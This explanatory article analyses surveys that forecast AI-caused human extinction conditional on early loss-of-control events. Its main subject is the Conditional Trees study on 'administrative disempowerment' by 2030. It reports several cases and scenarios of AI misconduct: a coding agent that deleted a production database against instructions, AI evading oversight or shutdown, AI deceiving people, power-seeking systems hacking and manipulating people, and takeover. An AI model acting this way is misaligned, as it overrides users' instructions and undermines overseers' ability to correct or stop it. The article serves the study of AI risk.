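# Forecasts of human extinction from AI, conditional on an early loss of control

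## What the forecasts are about and how conditional probability works

These forecasts estimate how much more likely human extinction by 2100 would become if AI systems took control of something important away from people in the next few years. For example, if AI systems locked part of a country's population out of their bank accounts or out of an election before 2030, someone who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% might raise it to 5%, or leave it unchanged. Very few researchers have put this question to forecasters directly. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main attempt, and it relies on the answers of a handful of people.

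The forecasts concern general-purpose AI systems, which write text and computer code and carry out tasks on their own. Developers train these systems but cannot fully predict how they will behave afterwards. A system may turn out misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes a wide split among experts over where this could lead. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. There are no past human extinctions to count, so a forecast here is a personal probability, which expresses how strongly one person expects extinction to happen.

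### Four outcomes that people often run together

Loss of control is the most loosely defined of the terms. It covers any situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that affect them, even if the loss is small and brief. In 2025, an AI coding tool wiped a whole production database after being told to change nothing. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) use this case in *The Loss of Control Playbook* to show how far official definitions differ. It arguably meets the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues' definition excludes it because they reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

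Stix and colleagues sort cases by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to interrupt. Their scale runs from "deviation" (the database) through "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain at great cost, to "strict" loss of control, for which their example is extinction. The strict category is awkward for a forecaster, because it is pointless to ask how likely extinction is after an event that already includes everyone's death. A useful condition has to be something that people could survive and perhaps reverse, such as a freeze on bank accounts that courts and engineers undo after a year.

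Such a freeze could happen without an AI system working against anyone. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions, and such opaque ones, that oversight becomes impractical. A bank could lose control of its own software in either way. The paper also distinguishes control from alignment, because good enough safeguards might keep even a misaligned system under control.

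AI takeover is a much larger event, in which misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future. People may survive it. For example, AI systems could run the armies, factories and courts while billions of people live well fed and perhaps content, but with no influence over where civilisation goes and no way of ever gaining any. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call this permanent human disempowerment and note that it could arrive gradually, through accumulated dependence, without any disaster. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly warns that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction and could leave humanity marginalised indefinitely. How many people a takeover would kill is disputed. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects a large share of humanity to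 die but thinks literal extinction is unlikely.

Existential catastrophe is a wider category that includes extinction and any other outcome that permanently destroys most of humanity's prospects. For example, a war with AI-designed weapons whose scattered survivors never rebuild would be an existential catastrophe without a takeover or extinction. It is less clear whether every takeover belongs in the category. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in treating an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation. He then needs a separate premise that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be such an event, and he grants that one can question it.

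McCaslin and colleagues count extinction as having happened if the world population falls below 5,000 at any time before 2100 with AI as a direct or proximate cause. Their definition includes events that would have been extremely unlikely without substantial involvement of AI in the preceding year. Sienicki and Sienicki use a stricter definition, which requires that no living human remains. A pathogen designed by an AI system that spared only a few thousand people on remote islands would meet the first definition but not the second. A group of people could have ordered that pathogen and released it, with the AI system following their instructions exactly, so AI-caused extinction does not require a takeover or any loss of control.

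Some forecasts give a single probability for extinction and disempowerment combined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked in one question for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who answers 15% might be assigning 14% to disempowerment with survivors and 1% to extinction, or the reverse. Readers also can't assume that disempowerment would lead to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people live in many places and in very different circumstances, and that some would probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster, so a case for extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail.

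### Base forecast, conditional forecast and relative risk

A base forecast is the probability someone gives an outcome without assuming any other event. A conditional forecast is the probability the same person gives that outcome assuming that another event, the condition, has happened. Climate scientists, for example, forecast the temperature separately for several air pollution scenarios, without predicting which one will occur. The relative risk is the conditional forecast divided by the base forecast. A relative risk of 1 means that the condition doesn't change the forecast, and a value below 1 means that it lowers the forecast.

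In an invented example, a forecaster puts the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 2%. She thinks there is a 10% chance that AI systems freeze a large number of bank accounts before 2030. If they did, her forecast of extinction would be 8%. The relative risk is 8 divided by 2, which is 4.

She has not said how likely she thinks extinction is if the freeze does not happen, but her other answers imply a figure. Imagine 1,000 possible futures, all equally likely in her view. The freeze happens in 100 of them, and extinction follows in 8% of those, or 8 futures. Her base forecast implies 20 extinctions in all, so the other 12 must be among the 900 futures without a freeze, which is a probability of about 1.3%.

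| | Freeze | No freeze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| No extinction | 92 | 888 | 980 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Twelve in 900 is about 1.3%. In symbols, with U for extinction and c for the condition:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U | c) + P(not c) × P(U | not c)

0.02 = 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.0133

The base forecast is thus a weighted average of the two conditional ones. If the freeze would raise her forecast, then the absence of a freeze by 2030 must lower it, here from 2% to 1.3%. Someone who would raise their forecast if the event happened but wouldn't lower it at all if it didn't has made a mistake, although the reduction should be tiny when the event is very unlikely.

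The same table also shows the highest possible conditional forecast. The forecaster expects extinction in 20 of 1,000 futures. If all 20 were among the 100 futures with a freeze, the conditional forecast would be 20%. In general, it cannot exceed the base forecast divided by the probability of the condition, P(U) / P(c). Anyone who gives 2% for extinction, 10% for the freeze and 30% for extinction after a freeze has contradicted herself, since the last two answers imply at least a 3% chance of extinction. People do make this mistake, and McCaslin and colleagues' survey checked for it and prompted respondents to revise inconsistent answers.

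A condition that someone already expects therefore cannot raise their forecast by much. An event with a probability of 50% can at most double the forecast, while one with a probability of 1% could in principle multiply it by 100. The base forecast also limits relative risk, because no probability exceeds 100%. A person who starts at 25%, for example, can never reach a relative risk above 4. It is therefore misleading to compare the relative risks of a sceptic and a pessimist without looking at their base forecasts.

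A ratio can compare a conditional forecast with either the base forecast or the forecast for a world where the condition is not met. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022) works through a forecasting market, run for points rather than money, on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022. The base forecast was 6%, and the forecast if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine was 18%. The market put the probability of that declaration at 5%. Filling in the table as above gives 5.4% without a no-fly zone. Dynomight reports that a launch was 3.3 times as likely with the declaration as without it. Relative risk, as the term is used for extinction forecasts, divides by the base forecast instead, which gives 3. The two ratios differ more in the bank example, where the ratio is 4 against the base forecast and 6 against the forecast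 for a world with no freeze.

### Evidence, cause and response

News that AI systems have frozen bank accounts can raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction, partly because it is evidence about the kind of world she lives in. If the news arrives in 2029, she learns that AI systems have become capable enough to do this by then, that banks gave them the access, and that nobody managed to stop them. These facts would be a reason to raise her estimate even if the freeze itself had no further effects.

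Statisticians know well that one event can predict another without causing it. In a later essay, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight notes that people with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin lowers the risk of death only a little, if at all. Similarly, the no-fly zone might cause escalation by leading to clashes between aircraft, or it might merely be a sign that NATO's leaders were in an aggressive mood and would take other dangerous steps. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, an essay from 2015, describes an imaginary case in which one hidden fact, whether Kim Jong-Un still leads North Korea, affects both who wins an American election and whether the United States suffers a nuclear attack, so the election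 result predicts the attack without contributing to it.

Forecasts about AI show the effect too. McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions, to suppose that by 2070 no AI system exists that is both generally capable and aligned with human aims. This lowered their forecasts of extinction, multiplying them by 0.8 on average, even though the condition sounds like bad news. Respondents probably took it as a sign that no AI that powerful existed at all, aligned or not, as the researchers themselves suggest.

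The event may also help cause extinction. AI systems that hold people's money could use it to pay for computers or human help, and a population without access to its savings or the internet would find it harder to organise against them. Sienicki and Sienicki set out a chain for disasters of this type: real-world effects, large-scale spread, failed intervention, civilisation-wide catastrophe and failed recovery. They insist that each link needs its own argument. A freeze on accounts is near the start of the chain, and someone can accept that it causes some harm without accepting the later links.

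The forecast also depends on how people respond to the incident. A harmful or alarming incident that falls short of catastrophe can work as a warning shot, after which governments pass laws, companies withdraw products and voters start to care. Sometimes a forecast alone prompts a response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which prevents many of the cases. A forecaster who expects a strong reaction to a bank freeze should raise her estimate of the probability of extinction by less than one who expects a weak one, and might even lower it. Some of the questions in *Conditional Trees* rule this out by including the response in the condition. One supposes that AI systems unintentionally kill more than a million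 people *and* that experts afterwards judge the world's reaction to have made no noticeable difference to the risk. The question about bank accounts and votes doesn't specify the reaction.

A single conditional forecast combines all three influences without showing how much each contributes. In the bank example, suppose that 200 of the 1,000 futures are careless ones, in which companies deploy AI systems they cannot control. A tenth of the careless futures end in extinction, and none of the other 800 do. The freeze happens in 80 careless futures and 20 careful ones and changes nothing that comes later. Extinction then follows in 8 of the 100 futures with a freeze and in 12 of the 900 without one, as in the table. The freeze is evidence of carelessness but has no effect on extinction, so preventing it would leave the chance of extinction at 2%.

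Suppose instead that all the futures start out with the same 1.3% risk, and that a freeze raises it to 8% wherever it occurs. The table is the same, but now preventing freezes would lower the overall forecast from 2% to 1.3%.

Or suppose that 160 worlds are careless, and that the freeze happens in 100 of these and nowhere else. The freeze frightens governments into acting, which lowers the risk of extinction in those 100 worlds from 20% to 8%, so 8 of them end in extinction. In the other 60 careless worlds, nothing prompts governments to act, and 12 end in extinction. The table is still the same. But if the freeze were prevented, all 160 careless worlds would keep their 20% risk, and 32 would end in extinction instead of 20.

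| What the freeze does (invented cases) | Forecast after a freeze | Forecast with no freeze | Overall forecast if someone always prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reveals a careless world | 8% | 1.3% | 2% |
| Raises the risk itself | 8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Sets off an effective response | 8% | 1.3% | 3.2% |

The last case is contrived, and governments could act on the danger without waiting for a freeze. Still, a forecaster who reports 2%, 10% and 8% could have any of these cases in mind, or a mix of them. McCaslin and colleagues did not restrict their questions to causal links, and did not ask in their interviews which links the experts thought were causal.

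This is fine for someone who wants to know how worried to be on the day the news breaks, since that person needs evidence. But it is a problem when a government asks what it would gain by keeping AI systems away from bank accounts. Dynomight's cleanest remedy is to have people forecast the result of an action that somebody will take or not take at random, as in a medical trial, but nobody can randomly assign losses of control to countries. The effect of preventing a freeze also depends on how it is prevented. A law that bars AI systems from banking would stop the freeze but might leave a careless world just as careless. Better methods for controlling AI systems could prevent the freeze and also remove much of what made it alarming.

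## The study that asked about administrative disempowerment by 2030

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin and colleagues mainly studied how to write good forecasting questions. They looked for near-term events that would be as informative as possible about a distant outcome, and used AI-caused extinction by 2100 as their test case. One of the events was administrative disempowerment, in which AI systems deny a substantial share of a country's people access to money, voting, movement, the internet, housing or work. Eight superforecasters and five experts made forecasts about it.

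### The interviews and surveys

The project began in May 2022. The researchers held 24 interviews of about an hour each, 21 with people who worked on AI or on risks to humanity (the "experts") and three with superforecasters. The interviewer first asked for a base forecast of AI-caused extinction, then for an event by about 2030 that seemed at least 10% likely and would raise that forecast a lot. The interviewer repeated the exercise for later dates, usually around 2050 and 2070, so most interviews produced a path of increasingly alarming events. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their ideas became one of the most valuable questions.

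The researchers found the experts through their own funders and contacts, so the group was not a cross-section of the field. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the chance of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. In an earlier forecasting tournament run by the same institute, the median expert put it at 3%.

A team of question writers turned the interview notes into 75 questions. That was too many to consider carefully, so the eight superforecasters first gave quick answers, spending about a minute on each question. Five colleagues who knew the experts' views well ranked the questions on the experts' behalf, but their ratings for events by 2030 were strongly negatively correlated with those the experts later gave. The question about administrative disempowerment was selected for the main survey because it had the highest "value of discrimination", an estimate of how far learning the answer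 would reduce the disagreement between two people. Its selection depended partly on the colleagues' guesses about what the experts would think.

| Stage | Date | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Between May 2022 and spring 2023 | 21 experts, 3 superforecasters |
| Snap forecasts | About May 2023 | 8 superforecasters, 5 stand-ins for experts |
| Main survey | July 2023 | 8 superforecasters, 11 experts |
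| Supplementary survey | After the main survey | 7 superforecasters |
| Combinations of events | February to May 2024 | 7 superforecasters |

In the main survey, the superforecasters answered thirteen questions and were told to spend about 20 minutes on each. The experts, who had less time, each chose to answer either three or six questions. The survey software picked these at random, so only five of the eleven experts saw the question about administrative disempowerment. The supplementary survey added two questions from the interviews, but only for superforecasters.

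The superforecasters were well informed when they took the survey. They had recently taken part in a long structured debate with people who were very worried about AI, and they remained sceptical. The two groups therefore differ in training, forecasting record and level of concern, so nobody can tell from the results which of these explains the gap between them.

### What would count as disempowerment

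The question asks whether at least one of five things will have happened by 2030. Forecasters also saw some real figures for comparison.

| What AI systems do | How many people | For how long | Comparison given to forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block access to all or a non-trivial part of people's money | At least 1% of a country's population, or domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP | A year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 |
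| Stop people voting in a national election, or throw out their votes | At least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy | One election | About 2.5% of voting-age Americans cannot vote because of a felony conviction |
| Restrict travel, for instance by revoking passports or driving licences | More than 3% of residents | Three months | The US No Fly List had 81,000 people on it in 2016 |
| Restrict the internet, or legal parts of it | More than 10% of the population | Three months | None |
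| Legally restrict access to certain housing or jobs | More than 5% of citizens | A year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

None of the five requires a misaligned AI system. Suppose a government orders an AI system to revoke the driving licences of everyone with unpaid fines, and the system correctly does so for 4% of residents. That would count, even though the government never lost control. The wording also doesn't specify how large the AI system's part has to be. If an official signs off thousands of automated decisions a day, it is unclear whether the official or the AI system is "responsible" for them.

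The criterion about money covers only AI systems that an organisation within the country has deployed or contracted. An AI system that escaped from a foreign laboratory and hacked into the banks would arguably not count, even though it would be far more alarming than a bank's own fraud software freezing too many accounts. The version on the forecasting site Manifold, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, leaves out this restriction. A commenter there still found the criteria far from the ordinary meaning of "administrative disempowerment", which to them suggested an AI system taking over a national government.

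The interviewee who thought of the event originally proposed something worse than the final question describes. The original prompt was a warning shot in which AI systems took away many people's power over their own lives in a major area of administration, for instance by blacklisting them. The event had to cause significant harm, and society's response had to be insufficient, such as a poor workaround or security measures that were only for show. The final question includes neither requirement.

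McCaslin and colleagues do not explain the omission. Their question writers tried to avoid events that were nearly certain or nearly impossible, and sometimes removed parts of a prompt to make the event more probable. A question about frozen accounts is also easier to settle than one that requires judging society's response. But the omission changes what a forecaster has to think about. In an invented example, a forecaster's base forecast is 2%. She would raise it to 5% if society responded badly to a lockout and lower it to 1% if society responded well, and she considers the two equally likely. On the original prompt she would answer 5%, a relative risk of 2.5. On the final question she has to average the two forecasts and answers 3%, a relative risk of 1.5.

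The researchers' question codes indicate that the same interviewee supplied two of the later events in the study. By 2050, AI systems would control many things in the physical world, people would die as a result, and policy would again fall short. By 2070, no AI system would yet be both generally capable and aligned. Insufficient responses were important to this person's story, in which society repeatedly fails to learn. The researchers kept the insufficient response in the 2050 question, which makes it hard to compare the two fairly.

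A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary asked why the experts thought a warning shot would make extinction more likely, when it could frighten leaders and voters into taking the danger seriously. The institute replied that very few people had answered the question. It added that this type of incident might not provoke a helpful reaction, or might be particularly hard to recover from. It also said that concerned participants in another of its studies had lowered their forecasts when the warning shots killed many people or did great damage.

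### The results, and how they compare with other events

The superforecasters' average base forecast was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%. The superforecasters gave administrative disempowerment by 2030 a 16% chance on average, with a mean relative risk of 13.4. The experts gave it a 37% chance, but their mean relative risk was only 1.9.

| Event | By | Superforecasters: probability | Superforecasters: relative risk | Experts: probability | Experts: relative risk |
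|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | 37% | 1.9 |
| AI system at a top laboratory found to have deceived people | 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |
| AI systems buying goods and services on their own | 2030 | 35% | 1.0 | 54% | 1.6 |
| Over a million unintended deaths, ineffectual response | 2050 | 6% | 23.2 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Power-seeking AI system shut down by its developers | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
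| High AI spending, alignment hard, little political attention | 2070 | 38% | 1.3 | 19% | 4.2 |

The million deaths would have to occur within a single year, and a panel of experts would have to find that nobody in control of the systems had intended them. Within two years, a panel would also have to judge that the world's response had reduced the chance of a similar incident over the following three years by less than 10%. These conditions imply that AI systems can kill on a huge scale and that people have managed to do little about it, so they would probably raise the forecast more than a freeze on bank accounts would.

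Shutting down a power-seeking AI system is a much milder event. It requires developers to try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it has, for example, taken over a bank account, hacked something or manipulated people into acting for it. Such behavior is disturbing, but somebody noticed it and tried to stop it, which may be why neither group's forecast rises much.

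Of the events that could happen by 2030, the experts gave administrative disempowerment the highest relative risk, 1.9, which is not large by their standards. When the interviewees chose their own warning signs, the average increase was almost the same, 1.89 times. The experts' largest relative risk, 4.2, was for a scenario that doesn't require anything terrible to have happened yet, in which companies spend enormous sums on AI, experts find that aligning it is difficult, and politicians pay little attention.

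The superforecasters' mean relative risk for administrative disempowerment was about seven times the experts'. This seems to suggest the opposite, but the average depends almost entirely on one person.

### One person's answer accounts for the 13.4

One superforecaster gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, a relative risk of 100. The other seven gave disempowerment an 18% chance on average and had a mean relative risk of about 1. Three of them did not change their extinction forecast, and one lowered it.

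(100 + 7 × 1) / 8 = 107 / 8 ≈ 13.4

The seven average about 1, so the remaining three must have raised their forecasts only slightly. The median relative risk for all eight is between 1 and 1.3. Most of these superforecasters would therefore change their extinction forecasts little or not at all if administrative disempowerment occurred.

One person also could not consistently hold both of the group's average views, a 16% probability of the condition and a relative risk of 13.4. Relative risk cannot exceed 1 divided by the probability of the condition, which is about 6 at 16%. This conflict can arise without anyone making a mistake, because each average combines different people's answers. The outlier's relative risk of 100, for example, was possible because their 0.5% probability of the condition allowed a value of up to 200.

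Another way to combine the eight forecasts is to average the probabilities of extinction before dividing. The group's average base forecast implies that the other seven started at about 0.27% each. If none of them changed their forecast, the average after disempowerment would be (10% + 7 × 0.27%) / 8, or about 1.5%, which is six times the base forecast.

A third method gives more weight to people who expected the event. If each superforecaster wrote down 10,000 equally likely futures, the outlier's list would include 10 with extinction and 50 with disempowerment, including 5 with both. For simplicity, assume the other seven agree with one another, each listing about 27 futures with extinction and 1,800 with disempowerment, and see no connection between the two. Each of them would then have about 5 futures with both.

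Across all 80,000 futures, extinction happens in 200, which is the group's 0.25%. Disempowerment happens in 12,650, and about 39 of those, or 0.31%, end in extinction. The relative risk is only about 1.2.

| How to combine the eight forecasts | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| Average the relative risks, as in the study | 13.4 |
| Average the conditional forecasts, then divide by the average base forecast | About 6 |
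| Pool everyone's imagined futures | About 1.2 |
| Take the median relative risk | Between 1 and 1.3 |

The last two seem to be better summaries of what the group believed. The outlier has little influence on the pooled figure because they contribute only 50 of the 12,650 futures with disempowerment. If disempowerment happened, the other seven would have predicted it much better, which is some reason to trust their views on its consequences too. That reason is not conclusive, because the outlier could be wrong about how likely a lockout is but right about how dangerous the world would be after one.

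McCaslin and colleagues checked whether the answer was a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, and concluded that it was probably genuine. They also defend the simple average, arguing that in so small a group, one unusual opinion may represent a real faction among a larger population. That is possible, but one person in eight is weak evidence of the faction's size. Even if the eight had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about half.

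The eight people may have imagined different events. Someone who gives disempowerment an 18% chance within seven years may be thinking of a government that uses AI to run a harsh blacklist, which would be little evidence about whether AI systems will kill everyone. Someone who gives it a 0.5% chance may be thinking of AI systems that seize control of a country's banks and that its government can't stop. The criteria allow both events, and the outlier's large increase would make much more sense for the second.

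### The experts' average as if it were one person

The experts' averages do fit together. Treat them as the answers of one person with a base forecast of 16.8%, who gives disempowerment a 37% chance and has a relative risk of 1.9. After disempowerment, the forecast is 16.8% × 1.9, or about 32%. The forecast without it follows from the rule that the base forecast is a weighted average of the two:

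0.168 = 0.37 × 0.319 + 0.63 × P(U | not c)

P(U | not c) = (0.168 − 0.118) / 0.63 ≈ 0.08

This hypothetical expert would put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 17%. That estimate would rise to 32% if AI systems locked enough people out by 2030, and fall to 8% if they did not.

The study's diagram may show a figure other than 8%, because McCaslin and colleagues calculated both branches by multiplying the group's base forecast by an average factor, using one factor if the event happened and another if it didn't. The reader who questioned the Forecasting Research Institute took the diagram to show that extinction was more than twice as likely with a warning shot as without one, a smaller difference than fourfold.

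The two factors can be inconsistent because the experts disagreed about how likely the event was. One of the five gave it only a 5% chance but would have tripled their forecast if it happened. Because that expert already expected no disempowerment, its absence would lower their forecast by only about 10%. Averaging such small reductions gives a higher figure for the "no" branch than the 8% calculated from the group's averages. In addition, the base forecast of 16.8% is the average for the whole expert group, and the five who answered this question may have started higher or lower.

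Excluding the expert who tripled their forecast would not eliminate the effect. The other four experts gave the event a 45% chance on average, and their mean relative risk was about 1.6. The experts' result therefore depends less on one person than the superforecasters' does, though an average of four people is weak evidence.

### How much the answer would be worth

McCaslin and colleagues ranked their questions by value of information rather than relative risk. Value of information accounts for both how much an event would change a forecast and how likely the event is. An event that would multiply someone's forecast by 100 is of little use as a warning sign if it almost certainly won't happen.

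To calculate it, one first needs a way of measuring how far apart two forecasts are. Let p be the old forecast and q the new one. The study uses a standard measure from statistics, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

This is the penalty someone should expect for sticking to the old forecast when the new one is right, under a scoring rule that punishes confident mistakes severely. Value of information is the average penalty over the two possible answers:

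VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

The calculation needs only three forecasts from each person: the base forecast, the probability of the condition, and the forecast if the condition is met. These imply the fourth, the forecast if the condition is not met. The Forecasting Research Institute's *voivod* package has a function for this case.

Someone who is almost certain that extinction won't happen has little to learn, so their value of information is tiny whatever the question. The researchers therefore divide it by the highest value it could have for that person, which is the value of simply being told whether extinction will happen:

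Maximum = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))

The result is the percentage of maximum value of information, which ranges from 0%, where no answer to the question would change the person's forecast, to 100%, where the answer would make them certain of the outcome.

For example, the outlier gave a base forecast of 0.1%, a 0.5% probability of disempowerment and a conditional forecast of 10%. Half of this person's total risk of extinction comes from the 0.5% of futures with disempowerment, since 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 0.05%. If disempowerment does not happen, the forecast falls from 0.1% to about 0.05%.

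| | Probability | D | Probability × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment happens | 0.005 | 0.3666 | 0.00183 |
| It does not happen | 0.995 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| Value of information | | | 0.00198 |
| Maximum for a base forecast of 0.1% | | | 0.00791 |

Dividing 0.00198 by 0.00791 gives 25%, the figure the researchers report for this respondent. The mean for all eight superforecasters was 3.55%, which put administrative disempowerment first among the events by 2030. Without the outlier, the mean would be about 0.5%.

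The other seven would have learned more from the question of whether experts would come to believe that a pathogen capable of threatening human extinction was possible and would become cheap to make. Its mean score was 1.37%, which the outlier's score of 1.2% barely affected. For the superforecasters as a group, the pathogen question is probably the better warning sign, even though its relative risk was only 1.9.

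Administrative disempowerment also ranked first among the experts' questions for 2030, with a mean score of 1.26%. The same formulas give a score of about 10% for the imaginary expert who moves from 17% to 32% or 8%, so the real experts would on average have learned about an eighth as much. This is presumably because the larger increases came from people who thought the event unlikely or who started with a low base forecast. The contrast between 32% and 8% therefore exaggerates how much most of them expected to change their minds.

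None of the differences between the questions' mean scores was statistically significant in either group, so the ranking could easily have been different with other respondents.

### Sixteen combinations of events

A forecaster might worry about administrative disempowerment only because it makes later disasters more likely. To study such connections, McCaslin and colleagues returned to the superforecasters in early 2024 with four events: administrative disempowerment, feasible extinction-level pathogens, a million deaths with an ineffectual response, and the shutdown of a power-seeking AI system. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the sixteen combinations of these events happening or not happening, and the probability of extinction given each combination.

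The combined base forecast was now 0.94%, almost four times as high as in July 2023. Five of the seven forecasters had not changed their forecasts. One had moved from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, and the second person's forecast alone contributes 0.6 percentage points to the average of the seven. The rest of the increase comes partly from the method. The researchers averaged the probabilities of the combinations and the forecasts of extinction separately before putting them together, which can produce a base forecast different from the plain average of the seven.

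The combined forecast would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%, if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high, or a little under 0.3%, if none did. These figures don't show the effect of disempowerment alone, because the other three events change along with it.

Isolating disempowerment would require comparing two combinations of the four events that differ only in whether disempowerment happens. There are eight such pairs. The simplest consists of a future in which disempowerment is the only one of the four events to happen and a future in which none of them does. If the forecasts were equal within every pair, disempowerment would matter to these forecasters only as a sign of the other three events.

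The researchers released the full tree of sixteen branches as a separate file. The version printed in the study has only four branches, covering just the pathogens and the deaths. It combines the futures with and without disempowerment, so it gives only a hint of disempowerment's effect. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both the pathogens and the deaths would occur. If both did, their forecast rose from 0.94% to 6.21%, or 6.6 times. Adding both disempowerment and the shutdown of a power-seeking system brings the factor to 10.7, which is 1.6 times as high. Most of the increase was therefore present without those two events, and the figures don't show how much of the rest is due to disempowerment alone.

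### How stable the answers were

The superforecasters had already answered the disempowerment question, with the same wording, in the snap round two months before the main survey. Their mean answer rose from 0.26% in the snap round to 3.55% in the main survey, and one person's answer rose from 1.8% to 25%. The same person's answer to the pathogen question fell from 43% to 1.2%, but the researchers had completed and changed that question's wording between the two rounds.

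Twenty minutes of thought may well produce a better answer than one minute, and this person might defend the later figure over the earlier one. But the other superforecasters' answers changed too. Across all the questions for 2030, the correlation between scores in the two rounds was 0.03, so a person's first set of scores barely predicted the second. The answers about 2050 and 2070 were much more consistent overall.

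McCaslin and colleagues posted the extinction question and four of the most informative events on the forecasting site Metaculus, along with questions asking for the conditional forecasts. By January 2025, 16 people had answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, and the community's forecast was 7.9%. By October 2025, 76 people had answered the extinction question, lbiii (2024), *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, and they put the chance at 2%. On Manifold, five traders put the chance of disempowerment at 34%. A companion market, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*, gave extinction a 34% chance with disempowerment and 8% without it. These figures are very close to the experts' averages, but apparently only two people had traded.

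The researchers also suggest surveying the original forecasters again once the 2030 questions are resolved, to see whether their forecasts change as they said they would. If no lockout on this scale has happened by then, the outlier should have halved their forecast, from 0.1% to 0.05%, while most of the other superforecasters should have barely changed theirs. The survey would show how well people's conditional forecasts predict their later beliefs, but not whether anyone was right about extinction.

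## Other surveys that link extinction to earlier events

In spring 2023, shortly before the main survey for *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a long debate between people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them which events by 2030 would change their minds. Some of those events involve AI systems killing people, swinging an election or learning to evade shutdown, so the answers are a useful check on the results for administrative disempowerment.

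### A debate that changed few minds

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people for an eight-week project. Eleven were "sceptics", who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were "concerned" participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks, where each had to summarise the other's position.

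Participants forecast existential catastrophe, which was defined so narrowly that their forecasts are much closer to forecasts of extinction than the name suggests. Apart from extinction, the definition covered only a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI systems govern billions of people who have lost all influence would not count. One participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that leave people alive.

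The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little to these small changes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to increased government and public attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is probably not the main reason their forecasts still differed.

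### Which events would change a forecast

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for informative events. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to answer and four that took about an hour. Participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers used the weighted-average rule to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen. Between five and eleven people in each group answered each question.

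| Event by 2030 | Concerned: probability | Catastrophe if it happens | If not | Sceptics: probability | Catastrophe if it happens | If not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI disasters, the second larger (ten minutes) | 9% | 37% | 23% | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| The same (one hour) | 5% | 17% | 23% | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| One AI disaster | 17% | 32% | 22% | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| AI swings a democratic election on its own | 2% | 20% | 21% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
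| Evaluators find dangerous capabilities (one hour) | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI system | 30% | 30% | 18% | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Leading alignment researchers halve their forecasts | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

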